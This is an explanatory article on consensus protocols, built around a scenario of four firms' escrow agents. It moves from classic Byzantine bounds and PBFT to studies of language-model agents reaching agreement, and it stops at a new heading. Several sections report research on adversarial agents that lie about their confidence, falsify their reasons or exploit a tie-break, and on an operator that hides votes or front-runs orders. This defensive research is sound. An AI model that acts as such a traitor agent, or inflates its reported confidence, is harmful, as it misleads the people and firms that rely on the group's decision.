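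The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem covers two or more participants that each start with a 0 or a 1. The participants are deterministic, so a participant's state and the message it receives determine what it does next. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but after any delay and in any order. A protocol is partially correct if participants never decide differently and both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes. A run is admissible if at most one participant stops and every message to the others eventually arrives. By the theorem, every partially correct protocol has an admissible run in which nobody ever decides.

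In the proof, a position is open if both outcomes can still follow from it, and settled if only one can, even if no agent knows this yet. For the four agents, it runs as follows:

1. **Some starting position is open.** Suppose all were settled. Some would lead to a refund and others to release, and one can get from the first kind to the second by changing one vote at a time. Somewhere along the way, changing a single vote, say the carrier's, changes the outcome. But if the carrier's agent crashes before it sends anything, the other three can't tell the two positions apart and decide the same in both. So at least one of the two was open after all.
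2. **The scheduler can deliver any waiting message m and keep the position open, if it delivers suitable other messages first.** Suppose it couldn't. Then there are two positions, one step s apart, such that delivering m in the first settles on a refund and delivering it in the second settles on release.
   - If s and m involve different agents, their order makes no difference to where the group ends up. But m followed by s leads to a refund, and s followed by m leads to release, which is a contradiction.
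   - If both involve the carrier's agent, the scheduler lets that agent pause. The others have to decide without it, because it might have crashed. Then it wakes up and can still take m first, which leads to a refund, or s first, which leads to release. One of these contradicts the decision already made.
3. **The scheduler repeats the second step forever.** It serves the agents in turn and always delivers each agent's oldest message. Every message arrives and every agent keeps working, but the position stays open.

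No agent crashes in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow such a run, because the agents must be able to decide without any one of them.

An untrusted operator is in the scheduler's position, although the theorem shows only that a bad schedule exists, not that one is easy to find. Fischer and colleagues stress that such problems may still have practical solutions. They prove, for example, that consensus is possible if a majority of participants are working at the start and none crashes later. Albouy, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* that consensus stays unsolvable with one possible crash even if the group may decide on a value nobody proposed. A comparable version of the problem is solvable despite any number of crashes if the group may produce up to two different decisions,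 but this doesn't help firms that must either pay or refund.

### Why one liar takes four agents

A crashed agent only withholds its vote, whereas a Byzantine one can send different votes to different partners. To see how many honest agents the group needs, suppose up to f of n agents are Byzantine and q votes make a quorum.

- The f Byzantine agents may never vote, so the others must be able to form a quorum alone: q ≤ n − f.
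- Two quorums share at least 2q − n agents. The shared agents must include an honest one, who won't back two conflicting decisions, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1.

Putting the largest allowed quorum, q = n − f, into the second condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

With four agents and one liar, a quorum is three, as it was for the four witnesses. With three agents, a quorum can be at most two, so two quorums might have only the liar in common. Suppose the carrier leaves the group, and the buyer's agent wants a refund while the escrow firm's agent wants to release the payment. The supplier's agent, which is the liar, tells the buyer's agent "refund" and the escrow firm's agent "release". Each honest agent counts two votes for its own side, and they act on conflicting decisions.

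| Liars to survive (f) | Agents needed (3f + 1) | Quorum (2f + 1) | Smallest overlap (f + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Adding a fifth agent wouldn't let the firms tolerate a second liar. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that when agents can't sign their messages, the minimum number needed to tolerate f liars is 3f + 1, so two liars would require seven agents. Signatures lower this minimum only if the network also delivers messages promptly.

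### When delays have a limit

On a synchronous network, agents that sign their messages can agree despite any number of liars. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives Dolev and Strong's theorem of 1983: with f liars among n agents, f < n, everybody can learn the same value from a leader in f + 1 rounds. The protocol works like this:

1. In the first round, the leader signs a value and sends it to everyone.
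2. In round r, an agent accepts a value only if it carries r different signatures, including the leader's. The agent adds its own signature and passes the value on.
3. After round f + 1, an agent that has accepted exactly one value decides on it. Otherwise it uses a default, such as a refund.

If a lying leader tells one agent "release" and another "refund", the two agents exchange the signed values in the next round, and every honest agent falls back on the default. With at most f dishonest agents, the liars can't introduce another value in round f + 1, because it would need f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest agent who has already passed it on. Dolev and Strong proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that fewer rounds are never enough in general.

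But an untrusted operator can break agreement in this protocol just by delaying messages. Suppose all four agents are honest and the leader sends "release", but the operator delays every message to the escrow firm's agent until after the last round. That agent has accepted no value, so it refunds the buyer, while the other three decide that the supplier should be paid.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, looked for protocols that survive this. They studied partial synchrony in the form described earlier and in a second form, where delays always have a limit but the participants don't know what it is. A protocol can't just guess a limit and treat every late participant as faulty. If the guess is too low, every participant soon looks faulty, and the protocol's guarantees don't cover the decisions of faulty participants.

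The table shows the smallest group that can reach consensus when up to f participants fail.

| Type of failure | Known limit on delay | Unknown or eventual limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Any number of failures | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Liars, signed messages | Any number of failures | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Liars, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

The last column applies to deterministic protocols and holds even for f = 1. In the middle column, signatures don't reduce the number of agents needed to survive liars. Dwork and colleagues prove this by comparing three situations, which fit the group of three from before:

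- The supplier's agent has crashed, and the other two want a refund. They must decide on one without it, within some time T₁.
- The buyer's agent has crashed, and the other two want release. They must decide on that within some time T₂.
- The escrow firm's agent lies. It treats the buyer's agent as in the first situation and the supplier's agent as in the second, and the network delays all messages between those two until both times have passed.

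In the third situation, the buyer's agent decides on a refund and the supplier's agent decides on release. The lying agent signed everything it sent, so every signature check passes. An operator can create this situation by colluding with a single agent.

With enough participants, these protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however long the delays. A conflicting decision would happen at a definite moment, and the network could still become prompt afterwards, so the protocol would have failed on a network where it is supposed to work. Only the arrival of a decision depends on timing. In the basic version of the signed protocol, n agents reach a decision at most 4(n + 1) rounds after the network settles down, or 20 rounds for four agents. The network may become unreliable again after those rounds.

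### Agreement with a leader

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented PBFT, a protocol that keeps identical copies of a service on 3f + 1 machines to tolerate up to f faulty ones. In the paper's tests, a file system that used PBFT was only 3% slower than an ordinary one. The four firms could use it to keep a common log of votes, withdrawals and payment instructions.

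PBFT settles the order of these requests but not whether a payment is justified. Consensus alone guarantees very little when the agents disagree. If two want release and two want a refund, either outcome counts as correct. The firms would therefore keep their own rule and apply it to the log, so that a payment instruction takes effect only if three votes for release stand at that point in the order. The software that applies the rule has to be deterministic, or its copies would reach different results, so ordinary code should process the requests even if a language model writes them.

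Suppose the log contains three votes for release, the supplier's agent is the current leader, and the buyer's agent wants to withdraw its vote. With f = 1:

1. The buyer's agent signs the withdrawal and sends it to the leader.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, the leader gives it the next number, 4, and sends the others a signed message with that number and the request's hash.
3. In the prepare phase, the other agents check the message. An agent that hasn't accepted a different request as number 4 from this leader announces its support to everyone. Once an agent has the leader's message and two matching announcements, which may include its own, it can prove that a quorum of three supports this order.
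4. In the commit phase, every agent with such proof says so. An agent that has collected three of these messages, including its own, carries out the withdrawal as soon as it has carried out requests 1 to 3.
5. The agents report the result, and the buyer's agent accepts it once two reports match, because at least one of them is honest.

The prepare phase keeps a lying leader from getting two different requests accepted as number 4, since the two quorums would share an honest agent. The commit phase preserves the order when the leader changes. By the time any honest agent acts on request 4, at least two honest agents hold the proof from step 3. A new leader must collect reports from three of the four agents, so at least one report comes from an honest agent with that proof.

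Some newer protocols save a round of messages, but they need more agents. *Odontoceti* (Vander Vos, 2025) reports that deciding in two rounds instead of three takes at least 5f + 1 participants to tolerate f liars, or six for one liar. Its two-round protocol was 20–25% faster than one already in use. Four firms that settle a few payments a day have little reason to recruit two more for that speedup.

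### What happens when the leader is silent

The supplier's agent has a motive to ignore the withdrawal. If the buyer's agent gets no reply, it sends the request to all the agents. The other agents pass it to the leader and start a timer. When the timer runs out, they stop taking part under this leader and ask for a new one, attaching their proofs for any requests that have passed the prepare phase.

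The next agent in a fixed rotation takes over once it has such messages from two other agents. It must take every request for which it has received a proof and propose it again under its old number, filling any gaps with empty requests. The others repeat its calculation before they accept the result, so the new leader can't quietly drop a request that an honest agent has already carried out.

If the new leader also fails, the agents wait twice as long before replacing it. Doubling the timeout eventually gives an honest leader enough time, unless delays keep growing even faster. One dishonest agent can't keep forcing leader changes, because a change requires messages from at least f + 1 agents, and the rotation allows at most f dishonest leaders in a row.

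A timeout in PBFT changes who makes proposals. It never counts as a vote.

### Deciding by coin flips

Randomised protocols need no timers. In the same year as Dolev and Strong's theorem, Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, showed that agents can escape the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem if they sometimes flip coins. With four agents, one of which may crash, every round goes as follows:

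1. Each agent sends its current choice to all four, including itself, and waits for three choices.
2. If all three agree, it sends that choice as a proposal. Otherwise it sends a question mark. It then waits for three of these second messages.
3. If at least two are proposals, it decides on the proposed choice. If one is, it adopts that choice for the next round. If none is, it flips a coin.

Two agents can't propose different choices in the same round, because each proposal needs support from three of the four agents. If one agent sees two proposals and decides, every other working agent sees at least one of those proposals, since it misses at most one message. They all adopt that choice and decide on it in the next round.

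Suppose two agents start with "release" and two with "refund". Any three choices are then split two to one, so all four agents send question marks and flip coins. If the coins all match, which happens with probability 1/8, every agent decides in the next round. Otherwise they try again. An endless run is possible but has probability zero, even if the scheduler knows everything about the agents.

Large groups may have to wait much longer. If 20 agents all had to flip the same side, the chance would be 1 in 524,288 per round. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the group's size, though it stays constant if the number of faulty agents is at most proportional to the square root of that size. His version for Byzantine faults also requires more than 5f agents, and he didn't know whether fewer would be enough. Bracha published a protocol in 1984 that needs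 only 3f + 1.

Firms would probably object to letting a coin decide who gets $10,000. They could instead use the coin to choose which batch of requests enters the log next, and apply the three-vote rule afterwards. The random variation in a language model's answers can't replace the coin, because a model that nearly always prefers release may almost never produce the match the group needs.

### What the operator can still do to the payment

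An operator that carries all the messages can't make PBFT reach conflicting decisions, even if it colludes with one of the four agents. It can withhold votes, but it can't forge them because they are signed.

The agreed log also prevents the wrong payment from the first example, if the escrow firm's agent pays only after its instruction has gone through the protocol. Suppose the buyer's withdrawal has become request 4, and the operator shows the escrow firm's agent only the old log with three votes. The agent sends a payment instruction, which can become request 5 at the earliest. By then only two votes stand, so the instruction has no effect in any copy.

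If the operator instead holds back the withdrawal itself until the payment has a number, all four copies agree that three votes stood when the escrow firm paid. A dishonest leader could cause the same result by numbering the payment first. PBFT guarantees a single order, but that order may be unfair. The buyer's agent can at least detect that its withdrawal doesn't count yet, because it has no matching replies, and the buyer's staff can pick up the phone.

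The operator can still easily stall the group by splitting it into pairs, as in the first example, because neither pair can form a quorum of three. Castro and Liskov rule out this case by assuming that an attacker can't delay working machines indefinitely, and every protocol needs a similar assumption.

The operator may even need to cut off only one agent at a time, as long as it is always the current leader. With each change of leader, the operator has to hold messages back for longer, but the agents also have to wait longer. After ten failures in a row, a ten-second timeout has grown to almost three hours, and the agents may remain stuck that long after the operator stops interfering. Vander Vos mentions this as a known weakness of timeouts that adapt to delays. The firms could cap the timeout, but then an operator whose delays always exceed the cap can stall the agents forever.

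Removing agents that seem to have crashed is worse. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, used timing to decide which members to remove, and Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker can delay honest members until the group expels them. If the operator did this to the buyer's and carrier's agents, the supplier's and escrow firm's agents could form a "majority" of two and release the money on their own.

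The simplest timeout rule, which treats silence as consent, is also the most dangerous. Suppose the escrow firm's agent asks at 9:30 whether anybody objects to the payment and takes five minutes of silence as consent. The buyer's and carrier's agents object at once, but the operator delivers their messages at 9:36, a minute after the money has gone. The rule guarantees a decision, but it lets the operator turn objections into consent by delaying them. Under a quorum rule, the same delay would only have postponed the decision by six minutes.

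## Agreement among language-model agents

Protocols such as PBFT assume that an honest agent follows its instructions exactly. Ordinary code does this, but a language model may not, even if it has no reason to cheat. If the four firms simply told their agents to talk until they agreed, the models would have to decide when to give way and when to stop.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this with a game in which agents had to settle on a whole number from 0 to 50. None of them had a reason to prefer one number over another. The game went as follows:

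1. Each honest agent starts with a random number.
2. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short reason for it. It also gets a summary of the previous round.
3. Each agent then votes to stop or to continue. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

A run counted as valid agreement if all honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

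The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without malicious agents ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

A few lines of code would have solved this task every time, because if every agent is honest and every message arrives, the agents can send each other their starting numbers and all adopt the lowest. The failures therefore came from the models' behaviour.

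Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious made agreement harder, even though none were. Compared with a prompt saying that everyone was honest, the warning cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time it took to agree. Perhaps an agent that has read the warning can't tell whether an outlying number comes from a malicious agent it should ignore or an honest one it should wait for.

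Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real traitors to eight honest agents running on the larger model. Even one traitor sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs hit the 50-round limit, and few stopped with a wrong result, so the traitors mainly damaged liveness. The stopping rule may partly explain this. With four traitors among twelve agents, stopping requires eight votes, so if the traitors refuse to stop, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going.

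These results came from a network in which every message arrived unaltered in the round it was sent, and the traitors couldn't drop messages, impersonate others or tell different agents different things. An untrusted operator can drop messages and show agents different histories, so it could presumably do more damage than these traitors did. The two models tested were small and came from one family, so stronger models might do much better. The traitors also used only one strategy.

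### Repeats with other models

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports similar results from a near-repeat with an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. Fifteen honest agents tried to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Any common number counted as success, and there was no stop vote, so each game ran for a fixed number of rounds. In one set of tests, with ten runs per setting, the group succeeded in 70% of runs without traitors, 10% with two traitors and 30% with four. By the 3f + 1 bound, a suitable protocol for 17 agents could tolerate five traitors. More rounds didn't reliably help. With two traitors, the success rate was 40% after 10 rounds, 70% after 20 and 20% after 30.

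The closest test with a recent frontier model is in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), which used a different game. Each of 36 agents chose red or blue and saw only its neighbours' choices. The agents earned money only if all 36 chose the same colour within 50 rounds, but half earned more from red and half from blue. Groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180 games (72%), compared with 165 of 2,160 (7.6%) for six older open models. The open models also played in some set-ups that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

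GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games in which the agents were arranged in tight clusters of four and couldn't send messages. It succeeded in 86% of games in the other set-ups. Jones and colleagues attribute this partly to how readily it gave up its preferred colour to follow the majority of its neighbours.

Following the majority can keep very large groups of agents in agreement. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), agents repeatedly chose between two equally good options after seeing what the others had chosen. More capable models can stay coordinated in groups of 1,000 or more, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*.

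But an agent can only follow the majority it sees, and an operator can influence which votes it sees. Suppose two of the firms' agents favour release and two favour a refund. If the operator hides one opposing vote from each agent, each sees a two-to-one majority for its own side. Agents that follow the majority would then never change their votes. Stronger models seem to agree more often, but none of these experiments combined a frontier model with traitors or missing messages.

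### Negotiating in words or voting through code

In the number game, the models decided what to propose, whether the others agreed and when to stop. The firms could instead limit their models to writing proposals and casting votes, and have ordinary code count the signed votes and declare the result. That code could implement PBFT combined with the firms' three-vote rule.

| Guarantee | Models negotiate in words | Models vote and code decides |
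|---|---|---|
| Honest agents never act on conflicting decisions | No, because a model can wrongly believe that everybody agrees | Yes, with at most f faulty agents among 3f + 1 |
| The agents eventually settle the order of the votes | No | Yes, once message delays become bounded |
| The votes eventually favour one side | No | No, because the models may stay divided |
| The decision is right | No | No |

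The second design keeps the underlying protocol's guarantees, which don't depend on what the models write. A model that votes foolishly counts as one faulty voter at worst. But the protocol can't make divided models agree, so the firms need a rule for that case, such as handing the decision to a person.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues built a system of this kind (*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, 2026). Agents submit a verdict with their reasons, and the code certifies the result only if 2f + 1 different agents have signed it. Otherwise it aborts and records why. The system certified a result on 72% of test tasks when the faulty agents wrote their messages without seeing the honest agents' messages, and on 64% when they could read them first.

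The code can still apply a bad rule correctly. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found such a rule in their own design, a fixed tie-break. Suppose eight honest agents vote five to three for "insufficient evidence" and two faulty agents vote "supported". The vote is then tied at five each, and the tie-break picks "supported". Five signatures were enough for a certificate, so the two faulty agents could get the honest minority's verdict certified. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed this and reduced the share of certified tasks by at most two percentage points. The firms' three-vote rule doesn't have this weakness, because a two-two split leaves the money in escrow.

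Models can also break a voting protocol by giving different answers to the same question. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested this by putting each decision to a model five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, but GPT-5 did so in only 61.4%. If the carrier's agent restarts after voting and asks its model again, it might sign a second vote that contradicts the first. The other agents can't distinguish this from equivocation by a traitor. The agent's code should therefore save each vote before sending it and resend the saved vote after a restart.

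### Scoring answers without a leader

PBFT replaces a leader that fails, but each failed leader costs time, and even an honest leader may propose a mediocre answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, present DecentLLMs, which has no leader:

1. Worker agents answer the user's question in parallel, without talking to one another.
2. Evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts.
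3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with ordinary code.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

Averaging the scores would let one dishonest evaluator shift the result by giving extreme marks. DecentLLMs uses the geometric median instead. If evaluator k gives an answer the list of five scores Aₖ, the combined score is the point z that minimises

‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₙ‖,

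where ‖z − Aₖ‖ is the distance between the two lists. With only one criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three evaluators give an answer 80, 84 and 0, the average is about 55 but the median is 80.

On 100 hard multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a leader-based system that needs votes from two-thirds of the agents and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. They assumed that the leader proposes a middling or poor answer that still gets enough votes, instead of running these systems with real leaders. The comparison therefore shows how badly a leader can do, not how leaders do on average. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to agree on the scores regardless of the number of faulty agents. The simulated leader-based systems slowed down with each additional faulty agent, but the simulations assumed the worst case, in which faulty leaders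 come one after another.

In a test on a single question, Jo and Park added dishonest evaluators to eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators but not with seven. The honest evaluators were still in the majority, but the seven identical sets of scores probably outweighed eight that differed from one another. The honest evaluators were also unreliable judges. With only one dishonest evaluator, a wrong answer had a combined score of 83.0 out of 100 and a correct one only 55.6. The bad answers in these tests contained advertisements or altered numbers, which are easier to spot than a subtle error.

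DecentLLMs assumes a known limit on message delays, which makes it poorly suited to infrastructure run by an untrusted operator. If the operator withholds different scores from different evaluators until after the deadline, the evaluators compute different medians and may pick different winners.

### Weighting votes by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to more confident agents. Each agent first adopts the answer of any connected agent whose confidence is higher than its own. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

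The team measured confidence in two ways. In the simpler method, they prompted the model to give a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. In the other, they fed the model's internal activity into a small classifier they had trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

The main claim is that CP-WBFT works even when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. With the classifier and every agent connected to every other, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3% to 100% on both maths and safety questions. For several reasons, this doesn't contradict the rule that fewer than a third of the agents may be faulty.

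The six "Byzantine" agents were simply weaker models than the one honest agent, for example GPT-3.5 Turbo compared with GPT-4o mini. They made mistakes, but they followed the protocol and didn't lie about their confidence. In one maths test where agents stated their confidence, 70% of the seven agents' first answers were correct. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right at least 65% of the time, which would be unlikely for traitors.

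The CP-WBFT test measured whether the system finds the right answer to a question that has one, while the one-third bound concerns whether honest agents can be sure of reaching the same decision. When six of seven agents are faulty, only one honest agent is left, so disagreement among honest agents is impossible. A good measure of confidence can sometimes pick out that agent's correct answer among six wrong ones. The team used only ten questions per task and chose them because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one didn't.

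Results were also much worse with stated confidence. On the safety questions, the share of right answers rose only from 25.7% to 30% when all agents were connected, and it fell in some other arrangements.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues, however, that a real traitor would lie about its confidence. If one agent reports 1.0 and the others report less, CP-WBFT's first step makes every agent connected to the liar adopt its answer. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one liar among seven agents reduced the share of correct answers from 61.9% to zero when all the agents were connected.

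The classifier's confidence score is harder to fake than a stated one, but only if someone trustworthy runs the classifier. In the payment example, each firm runs its own agent, so a dishonest firm could report whatever confidence it liked.

### Filtering messages on a robust network

Agents can also ignore the most suspicious messages. In their number game, Anand and Pappas tested a filter that allows for up to f traitors. Ordinary code sorts the numbers an agent receives, removes the f lowest and the f highest, and shows the model only the rest. With f = 1, the list 3, 21, 22, 24, 49 becomes 21, 22, 24.

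When all agents could talk to one another, filtering raised the success rate to about 100%. It helped even when there were no traitors. When the filter removed the six highest and six lowest numbers, agreement among 15 honest agents rose from 60% to 100% in ten runs, probably because the model had a narrower range of numbers to choose from.

Anand and Pappas point out that their traitors always pushed towards 0 or 50, the extreme values that the filter removes. A traitor who stays within the honest agents' range could get past it. The theoretical guarantee for such filters also requires a fixed rule for calculating the next number from the remaining ones. Here the model chose that number, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although the near-perfect results are encouraging.

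Answers in words can't be sorted from lowest to highest. Lee and colleagues therefore have each agent score the others' answers itself, in a method called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). With F as the number of bad neighbours to withstand, each round works like this:

1. Every agent sends its answer to its neighbours, meaning the agents it is connected to.
2. It asks its own model to score each answer it receives, and ignores any confidence that the sender reports.
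3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It shows its model the remaining answers with their scores and asks for an improved answer.

Since each recipient does its own scoring, a liar gains nothing by claiming to be certain.

The network needs enough connections to survive the filtering, so Lee and colleagues require it to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. After each agent discards F messages, the network is still at least 1-robust, so at least one agent's information can still reach every other agent, directly or through others.

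If the firms' four agents are all connected, their network is 2-robust, because even in the worst case, where the two groups are pairs, each agent has two neighbours outside its own pair. The four agents can therefore set F = 1. But the operator in the first payment example split the agents into pairs by withholding two messages from each. The resulting network isn't even 1-robust before the filter removes anything. SAC assumes that connections never change, but an untrusted operator can't be relied on to keep them fixed.

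The team tested SAC on groups of seven agents, usually four strong models, two weaker honest ones and one adversary. On 100 maths problems with GPT-4o mini as the strong model, most of the honest agents reached the right answer on 78–79% of problems under SAC, compared with 38–49% under CP-WBFT. On problems from another competition, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries. The honest majority was right on 93.3% of these problems with SAC and 10% with CP-WBFT.

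However, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. A majority vote on their first answers would have scored 100%, so SAC limited the damage from talking to adversaries but did not improve on those answers. SAC helped weaker agents more, raising their accuracy on 500 maths problems from 42–44% to 55–60%. It also needs many model calls, with seven agents making 91 over six rounds.

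Three adversaries out of seven is more than a third, but again this doesn't break the bound, because SAC doesn't guarantee that honest agents end up with the same answer. It guarantees only that every answer a reliable agent keeps after filtering scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. That guarantee may mean little if the model scores answers poorly. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent could discard its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

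### Models that fail together

All of these designs need a limit on the number of faulty agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for instance, treats a model's mistakes as crash faults and has 2f + 1 agents vote, where f is the number that may be wrong. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the number of copies is a poor guide to how large f can get.

Suppose each agent votes wrongly on 5% of shipments. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of four agents are wrong, which is more than f = 1 allows, is about 1.4%. With ten agents and f = 3, the chance of exceeding the limit falls to about 0.1%. But if all the agents run on one model and always err together, the chance stays at 5% regardless of the number of agents. An attacker can also cause such shared errors. If the operator alters an unsigned warehouse report that all four agents read, the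 false report may fool every agent at once, and the agreement protocol will then certify the wrong result.

Different models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

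The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a vote among them is less likely to correct the mistakes they do make.

These figures describe only cases in which both models were wrong, so they don't show how often a whole group fails. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) measured this rate for four models, using 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 questions, or 5.7%. A vote would have been unanimous each time, so no one could have detected the error from the vote count.

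GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also made similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), their errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3.

Some of this similarity could come from misleading questions or mistakes in the answer keys. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for answer-key mistakes on tasks that asked 15 small models to estimate quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing them barely changed the models' shared errors. Averaging 15 independent estimates should shrink the error by a factor of √15, or about 3.9, but averaging these models' estimates didn't shrink their shared bias at all.

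### Different models and checks without a model

Using different models still helps somewhat. On the larger set of models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by 7.6. Mixing developers and designs could avoid that extra overlap, but most of the agreement would remain. The study of estimates found no clear difference between models from the same family and those from different families.

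Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models. It would be safer to compare models' errors on past cases before choosing them.

The firms should also count how many different models the agents run on. If the buyer's and the carrier's agents run on the same model, one flaw in it can produce two wrong votes, which is more than a group of four can tolerate. For the group to survive the failure of any one model, each agent needs a different one. Even then, the bound holds only if no two models fail at once.

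Checks that don't use a language model may help more, because they tend to fail for different reasons. Xu, Ounis and colleagues compared two ways of catching faulty agents that vote correctly but falsify their reasons. One was a small neural network that compares the meaning of texts, and the other was a fixed rule that compares their wording. When each was set to wrongly reject 5% of honest messages, the neural network caught 0% to 8% of attacks and the rule caught 38% to 80%. The rule also gives the same result every time, so every agent can repeat the check.

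That still leaves many attacks undetected, and a fixed rule can only check what someone has written into it. For the pump parts, the firms could put a moisture sensor in each crate and have the code require a signed "dry" reading as well as three votes for release. A convincing but false report might fool all four models without changing the reading. But the sensor wouldn't detect parts that arrived dry but broken.

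## Ledgers whose operator chooses the order of transactions

The four firms could move their escrow onto a public ledger. A smart contract, a program that the ledger runs, would hold the $10,000 and apply the firms' rules to every signed vote and sensor reading. But somebody would still choose which transaction the ledger processes first, and that choice can determine who gets the money, even when the agents' judgement doesn't depend on the order in which they read messages.

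### From an agent to a final entry

Many ledgers are rollups. A rollup processes transactions itself and regularly records them on a slower parent chain, usually Ethereum. In most rollups a single sequencer decides the order, according to Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups Using Set Consensus*. Arbitrum's *The Sequencer and censorship resistance* describes how this works on Arbitrum One, one of the largest rollups:

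1. An agent signs a transaction and sends it to the sequencer, which checks it and puts it on a waiting list.
2. Every 125 milliseconds, the sequencer sorts the list and processes the transactions that offer the highest priority fees first.
3. It publishes the result, typically in less than a second. This "soft confirmation" is only as reliable as the sequencer.
4. Another program posts the transactions to Ethereum in batches.
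5. Once Ethereum has finalised a batch, its order is fixed.

Outsiders can't see the waiting list, but the sequencer can read each transaction on it, hold it back, ignore it, or put one of its own in front. Before step 4, the sequencer can also post an order that differs from the one it announced. It can't forge a transaction or record a false result without detection, so Arbitrum's *tx lifecycle* gives reordering and temporary delay as the worst it can do.

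Ethereum has no permanent sequencer. Transactions wait in a public queue, the mempool, and every 12 seconds the network picks a participant, called a validator, to propose the next block of transactions. A validator that ignores a transaction usually delays it only until another validator's turn, whereas a rollup's sequencer orders every block. But anybody can read the public queue and act on what they see.

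### Buying ahead of another agent

Suppose the supplier wants payment in a digital token, so the buyer's agent sends $10,000 to an automated exchange. The exchange is a smart contract that holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000. It sets its prices so that the product of the two holdings always stays the same, here 100 million. (Real exchanges also charge a fee, which this example ignores.)

If the agent's order goes first, the exchange's dollars rise to $110,000, so its tokens have to fall to 909.1. The agent gets the other 90.9 tokens, at an average price of $110. But the operator can read the order before processing it, and place its own orders before and after it:

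| Step | Agent alone | Operator goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Operator buys with $10,000 | – | Gets 90.9 tokens at $110 each |
| Agent buys with $10,000 | Gets 90.9 tokens at $110 each | Gets 75.8 tokens at $132 each |
| Operator sells its tokens | – | Gets $11,803 |

The operator makes $1,803 at almost no risk, and the agent gets 15.2 fewer tokens. Every transaction is valid and correctly signed. Buying ahead of a known order is called front-running, and trading on both sides of it is called a sandwich. The profit available from choosing, adding or leaving out transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

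The agent can limit the damage by stating in the signed order the minimum number of tokens it will accept. If it insists on at least 90, the operator can make only about $110 from the sandwich. If the operator pushes the price any higher, the order fails and the agent keeps its dollars. But the agent then has no tokens to pay with, so the operator can stall the payment by making the order fail every time.

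### Ordering attacks and cooperative AI

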